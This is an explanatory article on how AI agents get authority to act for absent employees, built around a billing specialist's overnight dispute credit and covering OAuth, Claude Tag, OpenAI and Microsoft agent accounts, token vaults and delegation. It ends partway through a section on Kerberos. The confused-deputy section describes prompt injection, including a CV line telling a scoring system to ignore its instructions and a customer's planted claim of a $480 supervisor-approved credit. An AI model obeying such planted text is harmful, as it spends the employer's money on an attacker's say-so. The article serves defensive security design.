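# Authorizing an AI agent to act as an employee who is not present

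## The problem: settling a billing case while the employee is away

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and operating other software. Companies have begun to run agents overnight on work that particular employees do by day, such as reading mail, closing invoices and correcting bills. Much of the software used for this work is designed for a person with a name, a login and a job that carries certain powers. Before an agent can act for an absent employee, the software has to accept the agent's action, and the employee, or someone with the authority to decide for her, has to have agreed to it.

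An invented case shows how one of those two requirements can be met without the other. Maria Ortiz is a billing specialist who may settle customer disputes of up to $500 each. At 02:10, while she is off shift and asleep, an agent working through the open disputes reaches a complaint about a double charge. It checks the account, confirms that the company charged the customer $340 twice, and prepares a $340 credit. But the billing system accepts credits only from a named employee.

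Nobody would object to this credit, and Maria would issue it herself in a minute if she were awake. But the billing system cannot determine this, and the usual ways of giving a program access to her account don't provide that information.

### What Maria's login settles

When Maria is at her desk, she signs in with a password and a code from her phone, opens the dispute, looks at the two charges and presses a button to settle it. The sign-in gives the billing system good evidence of who is acting, and the $500 limit on her account lets it check whether she is allowed to do this. The system treats the button press as a sign that she means to do it now, with this customer's account open in front of her. Its builders didn't have to handle identity, permission and intent separately, because one person at one keyboard supplied all three together.

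The employee's intention is the least well recorded. The database has no field for it, so the system infers it from a click. That inference has become less reliable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* that AI agents can press an "Approve" button themselves, so a click no longer proves that a person consented.

### How OAuth lets a program in

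Maria could leave the agent her password. The billing system would then treat the agent as Maria, and the credit would go through. OAuth, the standard most programs now use to get access to other people's accounts, exists to replace that arrangement. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with it. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The person can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. This document is still the published standard. Its draft replacement, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), keeps the same basic sequence.

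Suppose Maria connects the agent in the afternoon, before her shift ends. She is the user, and OAuth calls the agent's software the client. The client sends her browser to the authorization server, which checks who is asking and issues access tokens. She signs in there, so the agent never handles her password. The server then shows her the scope the agent is requesting. A scope is a label for a class of permitted operations, such as writing to billing cases. When she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the client with a temporary code. Hardt and colleagues recommend that the code last at most ten minutes.

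The software trades that code for an access token, a short-lived credential that the billing system accepts as proof of permission. The agent attaches this token to every request it makes. The software may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer. When the access token expires (after an hour, in Hardt and colleagues' example), the software presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without another login.

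This process depends on Maria having had a browser open in the afternoon. The standard requires that the client be able to direct the user's browser to the authorization server and receive it back. At 02:10, Maria is not at a browser. That does not matter if the refresh token still works. If the token has expired or been revoked, the client can get new tokens only by starting again, which requires Maria to sign in.

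OAuth can accommodate absent users. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a companion standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020, expressly allows for refresh tokens when the user is no longer present. Keeping access alive overnight is an old and largely solved problem, though some of the solutions are poor. Auth0's product announcement, *Token Vault Privileged Worker*, describes developers who built their own databases of long-lived refresh tokens so that agents could work unattended, and warns that one leak from such a database could expose every user's data. Auth0 sells an alternative, so it has reason to make the workaround sound bad, but a database of credentials that work in their owners' absence is plainly worth stealing.

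### What a valid token proves at 02:10

Suppose the refresh token worked and the agent holds a valid access token whose scope covers writing to billing cases.

The token is evidence that the action is permitted, but it is coarse. Its scope allows writing to a billing case, which covers a $340 credit to a customer the company charged twice and also a $340 credit to a customer it charged correctly. Yossif (2026) makes the general point in *Problem Statement* that a scope cannot distinguish two actions of the same class, however different their details. The scope also omits Maria's $500 limit, which holds at night only if the billing system keeps applying its own ceiling to credits in her name.

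The evidence is also slightly out of date. In the design that Hardt and colleagues describe, the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a new access token. After that, the billing system only needs to check that the token is valid. This saves a lot of work, and the lag is harmless for most purposes. But if the company had withdrawn Maria's authority at 02:00, a token issued at 01:30 could still have worked at 02:10.

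The token proves little about who is acting. OAuth covers authorization (what a program may do) and leaves authentication (proof of who somebody is) to other protocols. Programmers commonly look up the user behind an access token and treat the result as if that user had just signed in, but Hardt and colleagues point out that the standard does not provide for this. An ordinary access token is also a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, unless the system ties it to a cryptographic key that only the rightful client has. The token that arrives at 02:10 therefore traces back to Maria's consent in the afternoon, but it does not show that she is at the keyboard.

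The token also provides no evidence of whether Maria intends to issue this credit now, because she had not read the dispute when she went home.

### Acting as Maria or acting for Maria

How the billing system treats the request depends on how the company has set up the agent's access. Jones and colleagues define two arrangements, impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the agent has Maria's rights within some defined area and is indistinguishable from her to the billing system. In delegation, the agent acts for Maria but keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that she has passed it some of her rights. The record of an impersonated credit would read "Maria Ortiz, 02:10, $340", while the record of a delegated one would also name the agent.

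Impersonation, in this vocabulary, need not be fraud, since the company may have arranged it deliberately. Jones and colleagues observe that it can be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. It causes trouble for whoever has to work out later what happened, and sometimes for the employee directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a researcher, Charlie, whose agent uses his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers in a burst, and the database service mistakes the traffic for an attack and locks the account, which shuts Charlie out too. If the service could have told Charlie and his agent apart, it could have slowed the agent down without affecting Charlie's access.

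A billing system that records only one name for each credit, and requires that name to be an employee's, gives the company a reason to have the agent impersonate an employee. The company could avoid this by giving the agent its own account or by recording both the agent's and the employee's identities, if the billing system allows either.

### Approval time and action time

Maria gave her consent in the afternoon, and the agent uses it at 02:10. Yossif treats this separation as the defining feature of agent delegation and labels the two moments T0 and T1. T0 is approval time, when a person grants authority, and T1 is action time, when the agent uses it. The company runs the agent at night so that Maria does not have to be there.

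The agent cannot simply ask Maria to approve every credit, because she would have to be available all night. But if it never has to consult her, everything it does after the afternoon relies on a consent that named no customer or amount. Yossif adds that the problem grows with volume, since a person can set sensible limits on only a few actions at a time, while an agent can carry out thousands. Yossif's draft has a single author and proposes no solution, and no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has adopted it. Its account of the gap doesn't depend on that endorsement, because the gap follows from what OAuth tokens contain.

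Chen and colleagues, who cite Yossif, draw a similar line between authority that a person grants beforehand and evidence that the person agreed to one concrete action. In one of their examples, which is close to Maria's case, an insurance claim passes through four agents, which take it in, verify it, decide it and pay it. The paying agent may only send the approved amount to the customer's bank account, but they still want that payment to produce a record tying the amount and the recipient to the claim and to every step of the authorization behind it. This seems right for a payment that is hard to reverse, but it is less clear that a $340 credit needs as much. Maria could decide in the afternoon that duplicate charges below a certain sum should get a credit without further discussion. A mandate, which is a recorded set of limits that a person approves in advance, would put that decision in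 a form that a system can check.

Two more familiar arrangements look similar but are much easier to handle. In the first, Maria uses an assistant while she is logged in. It may find the double charge and draft the credit, but she reads the draft and presses the button. She approves the credit seconds before it is issued, so her intention is as clear as it would be without the assistant. In the second, a fixed script credits exact duplicates overnight while Maria sleeps. She or her employer can read the script's rule before it runs and work out what it will do with any given pair of charges, so approving the rule is close to approving its results.

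A script could have handled the $340 case. The agent is useful for disputes that no one could write a rule for, where the customer explains in four paragraphs that a discount never arrived or that a colleague of Maria's promised a refund by telephone. It chooses its actions based on the text it reads. Chen and colleagues note that the permissions such an agent needs may become apparent only as it works, so nobody can list what it will do at the time it is approved.

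### When the text misleads the agent

Some of that text comes from people who want money. The danger this creates is known as the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and one user gave the compiler that file's name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

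The compiler had a right to touch the billing file that the user lacked, and it had no way to indicate that it was relying on the user's authority for this work rather than its own. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Yossif uses the term more loosely, for any agent that uses a person's authority to take actions the person never set individual limits on. By that definition, the agent is a confused deputy even when it credits a real double charge. Hardy's narrower sense is more useful because it picks out the cases in which someone is taking advantage.

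Taking advantage of a language model can be as simple as writing a sentence. In a prompt injection, the agent reads some material and wrongly treats text in it as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the billing case, the customer could add below the complaint about the double charge that a supervisor has already agreed to a credit of $480 and that the agent should issue it and close the case. If the agent complies, the credit may well go out in Maria's name, because the token is valid, the scope fits and the amount is under $500.

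Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, so that a user's request could reach only the files that user was entitled to access. This works because a compiler can keep the file name a user supplies separate from its own operations. David C argues that current language models cannot separate instructions from data in this way, because both reach the model as one stream of text. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully curable. Training a model to give priority to its instructions, or marking the customer's words as data, makes an attack harder but not impossible. David C therefore puts more weight on non-AI safeguards that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model has read.

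David C cites with approval the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent at 02:10, because a customer can ask for a credit but cannot issue one. A company that wants its disputes settled overnight has to relax the rule somewhere and accept some risk. The risk from a single dispute looks tolerable, since it is at most $500 as long as the billing system enforces Maria's limit. But her limit applies to each dispute separately, and the token does not restrict how many disputes the agent may settle before she is back.

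## Whose account the agent uses

The agent has a $340 credit ready, but the billing system will accept it only from a named employee, so the company has to decide whose account the agent uses. It could lend the agent Maria's account. It could also set up a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, or an agent's user account, which is the type of account made for people but is assigned to a single agent.

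| Account | What the billing system records | What the agent may do | When Maria changes job or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own account | A credit by Maria Ortiz | Whatever Maria may do, up to $500 per dispute | The agent's access changes or ends with hers |
| Service account | A credit by a program, if the system accepts one | Whatever an administrator grants the program | The agent keeps working |
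| Agent's user account | A credit by a user with the agent's name | Whatever an administrator grants that user | The agent keeps working |

The billing system in this case would reject the service account but might accept the agent's user account. If the system only requires a user-type account, the credit goes through under a name such as "Billing Agent". If it checks the name against a staff list, the credit fails unless the company has added the agent to the list.

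### The case for Maria's account

When the company set up Maria's account, it decided which cases she could open and how much she could credit to customers. An agent that uses her account has the same permissions. It can't credit a customer $600, because she can't, and if her manager lowers her limit on Tuesday, the lower limit applies to the agent that night. Nobody has to work out a second set of permissions or keep it matched to hers.

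Employees can build workspace agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. The builder chooses how the agent signs in to each connected app. *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists two options, one of which is an end-user account, where each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves. Two people who run the same agent may then get different results, because each gets only what their own account allows.

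A more practical reason for the agent to use Maria's account is that some software accepts only accounts like hers. Her employer's billing system may be one example. The problem is common enough that Microsoft built a new kind of account to get around it.

But her permissions limit the agent less than they appear to. The company set the $500 limit for a person who reads disputes one at a time and stops work in the evening. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US government's standards agency, points out that agents can work at a speed and scale far beyond a person's, and that an agent with broad access may use tools or data nobody expected it to use. Maria's account may also let the agent do things unrelated to disputes, such as changing a customer's address.

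Sharing an account does more harm to the record of who did what. NIST objects to lending credentials to agents because it leaves gaps in accountability, particularly in financial transactions, which often need non-repudiation, meaning evidence good enough that whoever acted cannot credibly deny it later. If Maria and the agent both issue credits as Maria Ortiz, she can blame the agent for any of them, and she can't prove that a bad credit was the agent's. The time of an entry helps to identify who made it only if she never works late and the agent never runs during the day.

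Because the agent uses her account, its permissions change when her job does. If she becomes a supervisor with a higher limit, the agent gets that limit the same day, although nobody decided that it should. If she moves to marketing and loses her billing permissions, the overnight work stops. It also stops if she leaves and the company closes her account, until another employee connects the agent to theirs. A company that depends on the agent will be tempted to leave her account open, and the billing system would then keep recording credits as issued by someone who no longer works there.

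### Claude Tag's separate accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided against borrowed accounts for most of what its product Claude Tag does. Claude Tag puts Claude into Slack, a workplace messaging service, where anyone in a channel can tag it and give it a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes the product's June 2026 release as a beta for business customers. It is still in public beta as of December.

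Anthropic's post *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes two problems with having an agent act as the user. First, agents have become more autonomous, so they schedule tasks for themselves and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Second, several people may direct the agent at once. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging a program together in one channel, no one person's permissions will always be the right ones to use.

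The second reason is easy to accept, but it doesn't apply to Maria's case because none of her colleagues is directing the agent at 02:10. The first reason describes her situation exactly but is incomplete, because refresh tokens already keep the access alive after she logs off. The remaining problem is that the agent's decision would be recorded under her name, although she had no part in it.

In a Slack channel, Claude acts under its own accounts. It posts as the Claude app, proposes code changes on GitHub as the Claude GitHub App, and queries a company's data warehouse under a service account that an administrator has set up. The administrator groups credentials and other settings into bundles and attaches each bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace or to a single channel. Anthropic gives Claude a separate identity in each private channel and one shared identity for all the public channels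 in a workspace. In a legal team's private channel, Claude therefore can't open code that the administrator has made available only to the engineers.

The separation between these accounts depends on how carefully the company sets them up. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), an analysis by a security company, notes that for services such as Google Drive the bundle reuses the credential of whichever administrator connected the service. If that administrator signed in with a personal account, everyone in the channel uses that account through the agent, which creates the same problems as using Maria's. Anthropic's *Per-service connection guides* warn customers to always connect a dedicated account for Claude and never a personal login. The guides cover Stripe, a payment and billing service, so the advice already applies to accounts that handle money.

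If Maria's employer used Claude Tag, it would create an account for Claude in the billing system and give that account its own limit. The limit would have to be on the account because, according to Anthropic, a connector (Claude's link to an outside service) can reach whatever the connected account can reach, and the way to narrow Claude's access within a service is to narrow the account's access. If the billing system applies spending limits only to employees' accounts, Claude's account could end up with no limit.

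### What Anthropic has added since June

In July, Anthropic told users that Claude could use their personal connectors, the tools they had linked to their own Claude accounts, only in one-to-one messages, which run on the user's own account. By early December, Anthropic had turned on personal connectors in shared channels for every organization on its Team plan and also offered them on its Enterprise plan.

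If Maria asks Claude in a channel to do something that needs one of her own tools, Claude now shows her a prompt that only she can see. She can allow Claude to use the tool, allow it but review every result before it appears in the channel, or refuse. She can also save her answer so that Claude stops asking. If she agrees, Claude works with her permissions and records the work under her name. A colleague who makes a request in the same thread gets the channel's access, not hers.

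A personal connector is a sensible way to borrow someone's account, because the person has just asked for the work and knows it is happening. It can't be used for the overnight credit, though, because Anthropic rules out personal connectors for routines, which are tasks Claude runs on a schedule, and for anything else Claude starts on its own. A long task that Maria requested before going home might still qualify.

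Anthropic has not followed this rule in all its products. Scheduled cloud tasks in Claude Code, its programming tool, run under an individual user's account, while routines in Claude Tag run under the agent's identity. If a developer set up the same nightly job in both, it would act as the developer in Claude Code and as Claude in Claude Tag.

In June Anthropic also announced plans for just-in-time grants and user-level checks. Just-in-time grants would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently expanding what the agent can do. With user-level checks, Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's own permissions allowed it.

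Anthropic had not released the user-level checks by early December. It still promises customers that what Claude can do in a channel never changes based on who asked, and it confirms that Claude will summarize a document for someone who cannot open it if the channel's connector can open it. Customers could not easily build the check themselves. Claude can now identify itself to a company's own systems with a ten-minute signed token from Anthropic instead of a stored credential, but the token contains no information about who made the request.

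Anthropic also offers a coarser control on the user's side. Since launch, companies on the Enterprise plan have been able to decide by role who may use Claude in Slack at all. The current product's closest equivalent to a just-in-time grant is the consent prompt for personal connectors, but that prompt lets Claude use the user's access for a task and doesn't change the agent's own access.

### Shared connections in OpenAI's workspace agents

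OpenAI calls its alternative to the end-user account an agent-owned account. The agent uses one shared connection, and the people who run the agent don't have to sign in. Despite the name, the account behind the connection can belong to a person. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account when possible and to avoid using a personal account unless they understand the risks.

Agents in Slack generally have to use shared connections because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate whoever sent the message, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). In ChatGPT, the software can stop and ask the person running the agent to sign in to a connected app. A builder who has set up an agent with personal connections must switch them to shared ones before the agent will work in Slack.

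Personal accounts become dangerous when an agent that uses one is shared. Suppose Maria builds a dispute agent, connects it to her own billing account because that is the login she has, and shares it in a Slack channel. Anyone in the channel who can get the agent to issue a credit then issues it as Maria. OpenAI warns administrators that if they let people publish agents that run on their creators' credentials, other users may be able to see data and take actions as the creator. Even if Maria kept the agent to herself, a credit issued under her name could have come from either her or the agent. Once she shares it, the credit could also have come from anyone in the channel.

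Workspace agents can also start when nobody is present, either on a schedule or when another program starts them. The billing system, for example, might start one whenever a customer opens a dispute. OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) recommends the agent-owned account for work that needs a consistent connection and warns that with end-user accounts, the caller may need the right access to the app. A program that starts a run also presents a token that belongs to a user, and OpenAI tells companies to choose a token owner who makes it clear whose run it was. For the overnight disputes, a token in Maria's name would be a poor choice even if the agent had its own billing account, because the billing system would correctly record the agent but OpenAI's records would suggest that Maria had started it at 02:10.

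### Microsoft's user account for an agent

Many companies keep their employees' accounts in Microsoft Entra, a directory that also handles sign-in. Entra has long had accounts for software as well. According to Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users*, a set of notes from a project to build an agent of this kind, a software account cannot have a mailbox, join a Teams chat, appear in the organization chart or hold a Microsoft 365 license. Some programming interfaces also accept only users. To address these limits, Microsoft offers the agent's user account, which it recommends only where an agent has to act as a user or needs something restricted to users.

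The agent's user account belongs to exactly one agent identity, which is the agent's own software account and which Microsoft calls the parent. An agent identity can have at most one user account, and nobody can change the link between them afterwards. The parent comes from a blueprint, a template that a company uses to create its agents.

Before the agent can use the account, an administrator authorizes the parent to act for it and lists the permitted operations. That happens once. At 02:10 the agent's software then makes three requests to Entra, in a sequence that Microsoft sets out:

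1. The software authenticates as the blueprint, ideally with a certificate or a credential that Microsoft's cloud manages, and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a first token.
2. The software presents the first token as proof that it may act as the agent identity. Entra returns a second token, whose only purpose is to be exchanged.
3. The software presents both tokens together and names the agent's user account. Entra returns an access token for that account.

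The third token carries a field that marks its subject as a user, so software that accepts only users will accept it. No human logs in at any point, and none could, because the account can't have a password or passkey. Microsoft calls the last step impersonation, but the account is the agent's own, so the action doesn't carry an employee's name.

An administrator can put the account in most of the same groups as employees, which gives it those groups' permissions. If the billing system gives its $500 limit to a group of billing specialists, the agent could join the group and have the same limit as Maria without using her account. The agent can't hold privileged administrator roles or join groups that confer them. This restriction is useful because the agent works unattended and reads messages from strangers.

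Each of these accounts needs a license to use services such as Teams or email, and each takes up space in the directory. The project notes discuss giving every agent session its own account. A company with 100,000 employees, each running seven or eight sessions, could then need more than 700,000 accounts, while the default limit for a company with a verified domain is 300,000 objects of all kinds. The project also considered having agents take turns using a pool of accounts, but rejected this partly because permissions and history from one session would carry over to the next. Microsoft therefore suggests reserving the accounts for long-running agents that need a lasting identity. An agent that settles disputes every night is a good fit and needs only one account.

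The larger limitation for Maria's employer is that all this works only if the billing system accepts tokens from Entra. If the system has its own login page that requires a password, the agent cannot sign in with an account that cannot have one.

### Reaching more through the agent than without it

A shared agent with its own account creates a new problem because people can use it to reach things they couldn't reach themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, and Claude will if the channel's settings allow it. This can't happen with borrowed accounts as long as each person lends only their own. Tenable points out that Slack's GitHub integration works this way, using each person's own GitHub credential and showing them only what they could already see.

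Tenable, which has a partnership with Anthropic, took its concerns to Anthropic's security team a week after the launch. Its analysis focuses on the effects on Slack. People casually add colleagues to channels to keep them informed or to ask them one question. Once a channel has a bundle attached, anyone added can also direct an agent that can read or change whatever the bundle covers. In most workspaces anyone can join a public channel, and Tenable quotes Anthropic's own warning that for these channels "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control".

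Anthropic replies that the administrator agreed to this access in advance. The administrator decided what the agent could reach from the channel, knowing who was in it, and can match the agent's access to that of the least-privileged member, so that nobody gains access by asking. Sensitive connections can go in private channels. The channel also has no personal credentials, so nobody can use Claude to get into a colleague's private documents. Tenable adds that users can't bring extra privileges into the channel either, so Claude writes only to places the administrator chose.

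Much of this is persuasive. Companies often let people obtain things through intermediaries. For example, a customer can't issue a credit but can ask Maria for one. Whether the agent is a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was, depends on whether the person who gave it authority meant others to benefit from that authority. An administrator who lets a whole product team ask the agent questions about the code presumably meant the team to benefit.

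But the reply depends on administrators being careful, and Anthropic's advice on this is mixed. The June post recommends starting with a few channels and extending access "one deliberate grant at a time", but it also reports that the teams who get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start and cut it back later. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that an agent needs its own identity but complains that Anthropic's approach encourages broad and lasting permissions by default. Curity sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the June post's report about generous initial access partly supports it.

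The reply is also weaker for payments than for reading. The company probably loses nothing if a salesperson reads code that only engineers normally see, but it loses $450 if the agent credits a favorite customer that amount at the salesperson's request. Limiting the agent to what the least-privileged member may do would prevent this, but the agent would then lose the power to issue credits as soon as one person without that power joined. The company would do better to keep the billing connection in a private channel for people who may all issue credits, and to treat adding someone to the channel as giving them that authority. Anthropic offers no way to limit who may direct Claude in just one channel, so the company has to control this through the channel's membership.

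The planned user-level checks would help with the salesperson, whose permissions don't include credits. They fit the overnight case less well, because no employee has made a request at 02:10. The customer has arguably made one, but customers may not issue credits, so checking the customer's permissions would block every credit. The company would have to name an employee whose permissions the check would use. Maria is the obvious candidate, and the credit would then depend on her authority even though the agent was using its own account.

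### Choosing an account for the overnight credit

If the billing system allows it, a separate account for the agent is better for work that Maria isn't there to see. If she is at her desk and asks an assistant to draft a credit, the assistant can reasonably use her account, because the credit is hers. Tenable similarly recommends per-user access wherever the task allows it, and considers a shared agent identity appropriate for long-running autonomous jobs and automation that belongs to a team.

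Giving the agent its own account mainly makes it clear which actions the agent took. An entry that reads "Billing Agent, 02:10, $340" correctly records that the agent issued the credit, and anyone who later finds a run of strange credits can see at once which ones to examine.

Giving the agent its own identity also makes its access easier to revoke, though how much easier depends on how many accounts are involved. Anthropic argues that shutting off one agent identity is much easier than auditing an agent's actions across dozens of user accounts, and this is plainly right for an agent that dozens of people have connected. If an agent is connected only to Maria's account, the company could revoke that connection and leave the rest of her access in place. Revocation is also not always instant. When an administrator deletes a bundle in Claude Tag, Anthropic withdraws its credentials everywhere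 they applied, but a session already running may keep one for a short time.

In exchange, the company loses the automatic link between the agent's permissions and Maria's. Someone has to choose a limit for the agent's account, and $500 per dispute may be too high given how fast the agent works. The agent also keeps working after Maria leaves, which is convenient if she has taken another job but a problem if the company dismissed her for approving false credits and the agent is still following instructions she wrote.

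NIST calls for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, but bound to the identity of the user or system operating the agent. The Microsoft project similarly gives an agent a sponsor, a human who is accountable for it and appears as its manager in the organization chart. Microsoft automatically deletes an agent's user account when its parent agent identity is deleted, so an employee's departure doesn't by itself remove the account. If Maria is the sponsor, the company should name another one or switch the agent off before her last day.

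## Getting access when the employee is not logged in

If the billing system accepts the agent's own account, the agent can sign in at 02:10 without involving Maria. If the system accepts only people on the staff list, the agent has to use Maria's account, and it needs a credential that carries her authority while she is not logged in. Software can get such a credential in several ways. The billing system may be unable to distinguish between them, but some would let a thief do far more damage than others.

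What a thief could do depends on whether the software holds a stored grant or a power to name users. A stored grant records that Maria agreed to one connection, and a thief who takes it can use that connection. A power to name users lets the software receive a credential for a person it picks. The company may intend the agent to pick only Maria, but a thief could pick anyone the arrangement covers.

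| Method | Who consented | Secret to protect | Whose accounts a thief could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored refresh token | Maria | The refresh token, plus the software's own credential if it has one | Maria's, for the operations she agreed to |
| Token vault | Maria | The credential the software presents to the vault | Potentially those of everyone who connected an account |
| Worker that signs a statement naming the user | Maria, for the connection; an administrator, for the worker | The worker's private keys | Potentially those of everyone who connected an account of a permitted type |
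| Google's domain-wide delegation | An administrator | The service account's key, or the permission to sign with it | Every user's in the organization, within the approved scopes |
| Kerberos delegation on a Windows network | An administrator | The credential of the service that acts for users | Those of all employees the company has not exempted, on the listed services |

### Keeping Maria's refresh token

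When Maria connects the agent in the afternoon, its software can ask for access that continues after she leaves. Oracle's *Offline Data Access* describes how this works in Oracle's identity service. The software requests the offline_access scope and receives a refresh token that works only once. Each time the software uses a refresh token, the authorization server returns a new access token and a replacement refresh token, which the software has to store.

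Replacing the token each time helps expose a theft. Suppose someone copies Maria's refresh token and uses it at midnight. When the agent's software presents the same token at 02:10, the server can detect that two parties have it. By then the thief has had two hours to issue credits. Oracle designed Access Manager to detect such reuse and revoke the refresh tokens it has issued. This cuts off both the thief and the agent, so Maria has to sign in again before the overnight work can resume.

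OAuth ties a refresh token to the software that received it, so if the software has its own credential, a thief needs that credential as well as the token. Even then, the thief gets only the access that Maria approved. But a company that runs the agent for its whole billing department will probably keep everyone's refresh tokens together in the home-made database that Auth0 warned about.

### Putting the token in a vault

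A token vault is a separate service that stores refresh tokens and gives out access tokens on request. WorkOS's *Give a scheduled agent access to a user's Google, Slack, and Jira* (2026) explains how a job that runs at six in the morning could use the company's vault, Pipes. Each user connects an account once, in a browser. WorkOS stores the resulting grant as a "connected account", which outlasts the user's login, and refreshes the tokens itself. When the job runs, it sends WorkOS an API key (effectively a long password for software) and the ID of the user it is acting for.

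If Maria's grant still works, the job gets back a token, its expiry time and its scopes. If she never connected an account, or her grant no longer works, the job gets an error code that shows which problem occurred. The response also lists any scopes that the company has configured but Maria has not yet granted. An overnight agent could use this list to find out, before opening the first dispute, that it can read cases but not write credits.

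However, nothing in the request comes from Maria. WorkOS says that the API key authenticates every call for the company's environment. Anyone who has the key can therefore request a token for Maria or any other user who has connected an account, even though each user consented separately.

The vault is still safer than the database. Someone who copies a database of refresh tokens can use them elsewhere, while someone who steals the vault's API key has to keep returning to the vault for short-lived tokens and can do so only until the company replaces the key. The stolen key also gives no access to the accounts of employees who never connected any. But the thief isn't limited to one employee, even though each employee consented separately.

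### Letting a worker sign a statement about Maria

Auth0's Privileged Worker, introduced earlier as an alternative to the home-made database, is a vault with a stricter way of asking. The worker is the company's background program. It writes a short statement naming the user and signs it with a private key, which never has to leave the company's server. Auth0's *Privileged Worker Token Exchange with Token Vault* calls this statement the subject token. It is a JSON Web Token, or JWT, a standard format for signed statements that software can verify. For Maria's disputes, the exchange would run as follows:

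1. An administrator registers the worker's public key with Auth0, along with the network addresses it may call from and the connections and scopes it may request.
2. At 02:10 the worker writes a statement that gives Maria's user ID, its own ID, the time, a unique number and a reason for the access. It signs the statement.
3. The worker proves its own identity to Auth0, preferably with a private key or certificate, and sends the statement with the name of the connection it wants.
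4. Auth0 verifies the signature. It rejects any statement more than 60 seconds old, any repeated number, and any request from an unlisted address or for an unlisted connection or scope.
5. Auth0 returns a short-lived access token for the billing system. The refresh token stays in the vault.

The signature proves that the worker wrote the statement, but not that Maria asked for anything that night. Auth0 designed the exchange for cases in which the user hasn't asked for anything. Maria herself consented when she connected her billing account to the vault.

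Auth0 has tightened the design since its beta. In the beta, the worker could request an outside service's refresh token as well as an access token, which would have put the long-lived secret back on the company's server. Auth0's current documentation describes only access tokens. Auth0 also requires the company to list the permitted connections and scopes, up to five connections and 20 scopes in total.

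Auth0 was half right when it said in its announcement that these limits would leave an attacker with "only the narrow slice it was issued for, not every user's data". The limits do restrict which services an attacker can reach. If the company allows the worker to use only the billing connection, a thief can't use a stolen key to read anyone's mail. But Auth0 documents no setting that restricts which users a worker may name. With only the documented settings, a thief could use a key meant for Maria's disputes to get billing tokens for every other employee who had connected a billing account. The company could have its own program refuse to sign for anyone but Maria, but a thief with the key could sign requests without that program.

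The list of network addresses is a better defense, because someone calling from another address can't use a copied key. It doesn't help if the intruder has taken over the server the worker runs on. It also covers only requests to Auth0, so the billing system determines whether an access token that Auth0 has already issued works from another address.

The reason for access can be up to 256 characters long, and Auth0's example is an automated nightly sync for a compliance report. Auth0 records the reason in the company's logs, which will help an investigator. But the worker supplies its own reason, and a thief could supply the same one.

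### Giving software access to the whole organization

Suppose a customer claims that Maria promised a discount by email. The agent may want to check her sent mail, which her employer keeps in Google Workspace, Google's package of mail, calendars and documents for companies. Through domain-wide delegation, an administrator can let a service account read it without asking Maria. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes the procedure. A super administrator, who has the highest level of access, enters the service account's ID and a list of scopes in an online console and authorizes them. If the company has turned on multi-party approval, a second super administrator must also approve.

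After that, the software can reach any user's data within those scopes. It writes a JWT with Maria's address in the subject field, signs it as the service account and sends it to Google, which returns a short-lived access token for her. Google's developer guide explains that the software then acts as Maria, not as the service account. The software can get a token for the finance director by putting the director's address in the same field.

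Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* says that scopes restrict the types of data a service account can reach but not the users it can impersonate. Google advises companies to avoid domain-wide delegation if a service account acting as itself or ordinary user consent would be enough, and to reserve it for critical business needs that require bypassing consent.

Some tasks need the power to act as any employee because they involve every employee. A company that is moving to Google Workspace has to copy everyone's mail, and it can't sensibly wait for thousands of employees to click "Allow". Looking up one email from one billing specialist doesn't need that power, and Maria could have approved the access herself in the afternoon.

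Companies that use domain-wide delegation can avoid keeping a key file that someone could copy. *Using domain-wide delegation without service account keys, Java edition*, a 2025 guide for programmers, describes a setup in which the administrator gives the service account permission to create tokens for itself, and the software asks Google to sign the JWT with a key that Google manages. But anyone who can run code as the service account, or who has permission to sign for it, can still name any user in the JWT. Google therefore recommends putting the account in its own project and letting as few people as possible edit that project.

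### How Windows networks dealt with the same problem

Microsoft faced this problem more than twenty years ago. Many company networks use Kerberos, a protocol in which a central server, the Key Distribution Center, issues tickets that prove who someone is. An employee logs in once and receives a ticket-granting ticket, which her computer exchanges for a separate ticket to each service she uses. The problem arose when one service had to call another on her behalf.

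In Windows 2000, her computer could forward her ticket-granting ticket to the service, which could then act as her anywhere on the network. As Brown explains in *Exploring S4U Kerberos Extensions in Windows Server 2003*, very few organizations used this option, because anyone who broke into such a service got every credential it held. Microsoft replaced this option with two extensions, Service for User to Self (S4U2Self) and Service for User to Proxy (S4U2Proxy).

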